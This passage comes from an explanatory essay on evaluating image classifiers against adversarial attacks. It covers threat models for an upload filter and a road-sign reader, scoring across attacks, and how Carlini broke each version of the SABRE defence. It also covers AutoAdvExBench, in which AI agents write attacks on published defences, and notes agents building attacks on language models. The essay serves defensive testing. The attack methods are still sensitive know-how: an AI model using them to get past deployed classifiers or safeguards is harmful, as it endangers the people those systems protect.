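White-box access is more plausible for the carmaker's classifier than for the site's filter. The filter stays on the site's own servers, but every car is sold with a copy of the carmaker's classifier, which a determined buyer might extract. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* describes a case like this with the antivirus product Cylance. People worked out from the product which pieces of text it treated as signs of a harmless program, then got malicious files past it by adding that text. The paper counts software in customers'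 hands among the few cases where a robust model is the best remedy.

The carmaker should therefore search for patches with full knowledge of the model, render them in realistic light, and score a whole approach to the sign instead of single video frames. The two lists end up with little in common:

| | Upload filter | Road-sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| What must survive | Content that viewers recognise | Nothing, or a sign that looks normal |
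| What the attacker controls | The whole image file | The sign, and objects or light near it |
| Practice attempts | Few per account | Many, for somebody who owns the car |
| Cheap attacks | Inversion, rotation, cropping, borders | Bags, paint, blank stickers, turning the sign |
| Strong search | All combinations of simple edits; transfer from several surrogates | White-box search for printed patches |
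| Combination | Inversion, rotation and a new background | A sticker in low sun or rain |
| Hard unaltered images | Prohibited pictures that the filter passed and users reported | Faded or snow-covered signs; signs printed on T-shirts |
| Held back from training | Warping, swapped colour channels | Projected light, long strips of tape |

### Scoring several attacks together

Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 90%, 85% and 80% under three attacks. The attacks cause errors on 10%, 15% and 20% of the images. If every image that fails under either of the weaker attacks also fails under the strongest, union accuracy is 80%. If no image fails under more than one attack, 45% of the images fail under some attack and union accuracy is 55%. In general, with accuracies $a_k$ and union accuracy $U$,

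$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_k (1-a_k)\Big) \;\le\; U \;\le\; \min_k a_k$$

The average, 85%, is above this entire range. An average is never lower than union accuracy and can be much higher. The three separate accuracies do not determine union accuracy, so the tester has to record results for each image.

A face classifier in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) is an extreme example of how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. It was trained with MID, a method meant to protect the privacy of the training data. Its accuracy was 88.8% under Square Attack, but 0.9%, 0.9% and 16.9% under the other three attacks in AutoAttack. A tester who used only Square Attack would have thought it highly robust. Its average accuracy across the four attacks was 26.9%, but its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under every attack, was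 0%.

Each score fits a different kind of attacker. Union accuracy fits an attacker who can find the attack that works on each image, by studying the model or by trying every attack. The lowest single accuracy fits one who picks the best method overall and uses it every time. An average fits attackers who choose methods regardless of what works, and it can weight each method by how common or harmful it is.

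The choice of score can decide which classifier an owner buys. Here are two imaginary filters:

| Attack | Share of attempts | Accuracy of filter A | Accuracy of filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 60% | 95% | 80% |
| Rotation | 35% | 90% | 78% |
| Transferred pixel changes | 5% | 40% | 70% |
| Plain average | | 75% | 76% |
| Lowest accuracy | | 40% | 70% |
| Average weighted by share | | 90.5% | 78.8% |

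Filter A is much better against the attempts the site receives now, but attackers switch to methods that work. If the site installs A and transferred changes grow to half of all attempts, with inversion at 30% and rotation at 20%, A's weighted accuracy would fall to 66.5%, while B's would be 74.6%.

An owner can anticipate some of this from the attacker's costs. If a successful upload is worth $g$ to the attacker, and each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $s$, the expected profit per attempt is $gs - c$. Suppose $g$ is $5. Against filter A, inversion succeeds 5% of the time and costs perhaps a cent, so it earns 24 cents per attempt on average. A transferred attack succeeds 60% of the time, but if it takes $4 of labour, it loses a dollar. If somebody sells a tool that cuts the cost to 10 cents, the same attack earns $2.90. The owner should then give transferred attacks much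 more weight, even before they appear in the site's records.

### How a test overstates robustness

A weak search for adversarial examples inflates any of these scores and can reverse a ranking, as with the defences on RobustBench. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one adversarially trained ImageNet classifier was 2.4 points ahead of another under 100 steps of PGD but 0.7 points behind it under AutoAttack.

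Errors are much larger when a defence hides the gradient, because the attack then steps in useless directions. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined SABRE, a defence that processes each picture before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The SABRE paper, accepted at a leading security conference, claimed that the defence cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

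Several of SABRE's published results could not have been right. Its reported accuracy was about 93% under $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.5, a limit that lets the attacker turn every picture plain grey. On a set of spoken commands, it scored 83.6% without an attack, 91.2% under an attack with one gradient step and 95.7% under one with twenty. More steps should never help the defender, because an attacker can always keep the best result so far.

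Carlini found the cause in the evaluation code. If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, an attacker can run it normally but pretend, when computing the gradient, that it leaves the picture unchanged. The SABRE code did this to a processing step that already had a good gradient, and so replaced it with a worse one. Carlini deleted the replacement, and the defence collapsed. Its designers then released three more versions, and he broke each with one small change:

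| Version | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A crude substitute for a good gradient | Removed the substitute | 0% |
| Second | A rounding step whose gradient pointed the wrong way | Used the crude substitute for that step | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels, which made the gradient zero | Ignored the rounding during the search and restored it for the final test | 0% |
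| Fourth | Gradient steps that raised accuracy to 100% | Stepped in the opposite direction | 4% |

For the second version of SABRE, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network himself from the designers' code, so they could object that the network was not theirs. They supplied a trained network with the third version. On MNIST, his attack on the second version succeeded only 21% of the time, because rounding every pixel to black or white removes many small changes. But earlier work had reported a 13% success rate against such rounding alone, so the rest of SABRE seemed to weaken the defence.

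SABRE's designers described it as robust to adaptive attacks. According to Carlini, they meant that AutoAttack did no better than PGD against it. But AutoAttack's creators regard it as a complement to adaptive attacks. SABRE's designers also told Carlini that they intended it to resist only the attacks in their paper, so an attacker who had read the paper would probably be able to defeat it by using a different attack.

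A tester can catch most of these failures with simple checks from the 2019 checklist *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single large step. The tester should also try random noise, an attack that needs no gradient and an attack that uses only the predicted class. Removing each part of the defence in turn shows what it contributes. Carlini gave GPT-4 the checklist and images of parts of the SABRE paper, and it identified both impossible results. He had told it which passage or figure to look at and that the evaluation might be flawed, so this was much easier than reviewing the paper unaided.

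### Why no single attack is strongest

Passing these checks does not mean that the tester has used the strongest attack. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, took well-known attacks apart and recombined the pieces. Each attack makes six choices: one of four loss functions, one of three ways to rank the pixels by importance, one of three distance measures, one of four methods for taking steps, whether to start from a random point, and whether to rewrite the pixel values so that they always stay in range. That makes

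$$4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 576$$

attacks, of which only eight were already known.

The researchers ran the attacks on seven datasets, against ordinary and adversarially trained models. They plotted accuracy against the attacker's budget, which included computing time as well as the size of the change to the image. They then built a combined curve from the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget, and ranked each attack by how far its own curve lay from the combined one. For example, if one attack lowers accuracy to 60% at a small budget and 20% at a large one, and another lowers it to 50% and 30%, the combined curve runs through 50% and 20%.

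No attack was best in every setting, and the ranking depended strongly on the kind of data, the threat model and whether the model had adversarial training. The benefit of a single attack component also depended on what the researchers combined it with. An attack that did well in somebody else's paper may therefore be weak against the tester's own model.

The combined curve may not show the worst case, because it uses the single best attack for all images at each budget. Choosing the best attack for each image could lower accuracy further. All 576 attacks also make norm-bounded changes with full access to the model, so an owner cannot use the experiment to choose between patches and rotations.

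### AI systems that write adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack takes expert labour because someone has to read the defence's code and work out what is special about it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models can do this work. It has 51 implementations of published defences and another 24 from a self-study course, which were rewritten to be easy to analyse. An AI agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within a fixed norm limit. The attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half of what it was without an attack.

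| Attacker | Course exercises | Published defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did about equally well on the exercises, which use tidy code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the published defences as the other model.

A preprint of the same work by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) shows where the agents failed. They had to complete four tasks in order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single gradient step work on 13, and broke 11 with a full attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

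An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, but a success proves that the defence can be broken, as long as the altered images obey the limit. An agent should succeed more often than these rates suggest if the owner's code is recent and well documented. The models also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably break more defences. An agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the preprint, so there is little reason not to try one. In a related field, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

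### A contest without a list of permitted attacks

A defender can also let attackers choose the method. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest of this kind in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get its code and weights, and could submit any picture, including an ordinary photograph. The attacker would win if the classifier answered "bicycle" for a picture that every human judge agreed clearly showed a bird, or the reverse.

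A single successful adversarial picture would break a defence, so robust accuracy would not be calculated. The classifier could abstain without being marked wrong, but it had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, so it could not abstain on everything. Each new defence also had to withstand every adversarial picture from earlier rounds. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

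The organisers planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that alter pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. They expected many entrants to tailor defences to these three, which was one reason they wanted the open contest. The open contest was to begin once researchers could conclusively beat the fixed attacks. There appears to be no published record that it took place or that anybody won the prize.

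The contest's rules avoid several of the problems with norm limits because people decide what each picture shows and no distance measure is used. But a defense that survived for 90 days would have been impressive only to the extent that attackers tried hard, which depends on the prize. The task also had just two classes, which nobody confuses. An upload filter has to handle borderline pictures that the judges would disagree about, and the contest would have excluded all of these.

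### One family in depth or many in outline

Researchers disagree about how to use limited testing resources. Carlini's talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, supports concentrating on one well-defined problem. If the goal is a precise function of the image and the model has a gradient, a program can search for failures automatically. Carlini says he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers works. The preprint of *AutoAdvExBench* counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. If specialists so often make mistakes when testing against one family of attacks, an owner who tests against ten may get unreliable results for all of them.

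Sheatsley and colleagues want future studies to test attacks beyond the few in common use and to fit the tests to the setting. Brown and colleagues also favour testing against a wide range of attacks, because a model that is robust to one attack may not be robust to another.

The owner can resolve much of this conflict by treating finding weaknesses and claiming robustness as separate tasks. If a rough test makes the classifier fail, anyone can check the altered picture to confirm the weakness, but passing a rough test is little evidence of robustness. The owner can therefore start with quick tests across every family on the list, fix or accept the failures, and save the thorough adaptive search for the families where the classifier seems robust. For comparing two research defences, however, it is better to test a single family thoroughly, since both defences need to be tested against the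 same carefully tuned attack.

### Official guidance and when a firm should worry

NIST describes its taxonomy of attacks, published in March 2025, as voluntary guidance on identifying, addressing and managing the risks. The taxonomy's intended readers include people who deploy and evaluate AI systems as well as those who build them, according to The National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*. Its standard terms are useful when a system's owner hires an outside tester, because both sides need to mean the same thing by "black-box".

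*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, which appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2025, asks whether a firm needs a robust model at all. Its calculation resembles Goodfellow's break-even share, but allows a successful attack to cost more than an ordinary error. It assumes that every attack fools an ordinary model, and that a robust model does as well on attacked images as on clean ones. Write $A$ for the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ for the share of images that are attacks, and $k$ for how many times as much an attacker's success costs as an ordinary error. Leaving out training costs, the robust model is worthwhile if the accuracy it gives up, $z$, satisfies

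$$z < \frac{k\,p\,A}{1 - p + k\,p}$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of images are attacks and all errors cost the same, the firm should give up at most 0.95 points of accuracy. If an attacker's success costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the limit rises to nearly 48 points. The result therefore depends mostly on the cost ratio $k$ and the share of attacked images $p$, which firms rarely know. The formula also overestimates the robust model's performance, because in practice that model is less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

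To estimate $p$, the paper recommends auditing a random sample of predictions. If reviewers check 1,000 and find no attacks, the firm can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.3% of images, provided the reviewers would recognise an attack. This offers little reassurance for a road-sign reader, because a single successful attack could kill somebody.

The paper advises most firms to try other measures before a robust model. In one case, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. A more robust face classifier might have helped, but the paper favors requiring people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key. It recommends a robust model mainly for governments and their suppliers, for firms whose models go into other companies' products,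 and for targets, such as banks, where a successful attack pays well. Other firms should still keep robustness in their long-term plans, since better conventional security could eventually leave the classifier as the easiest way in.
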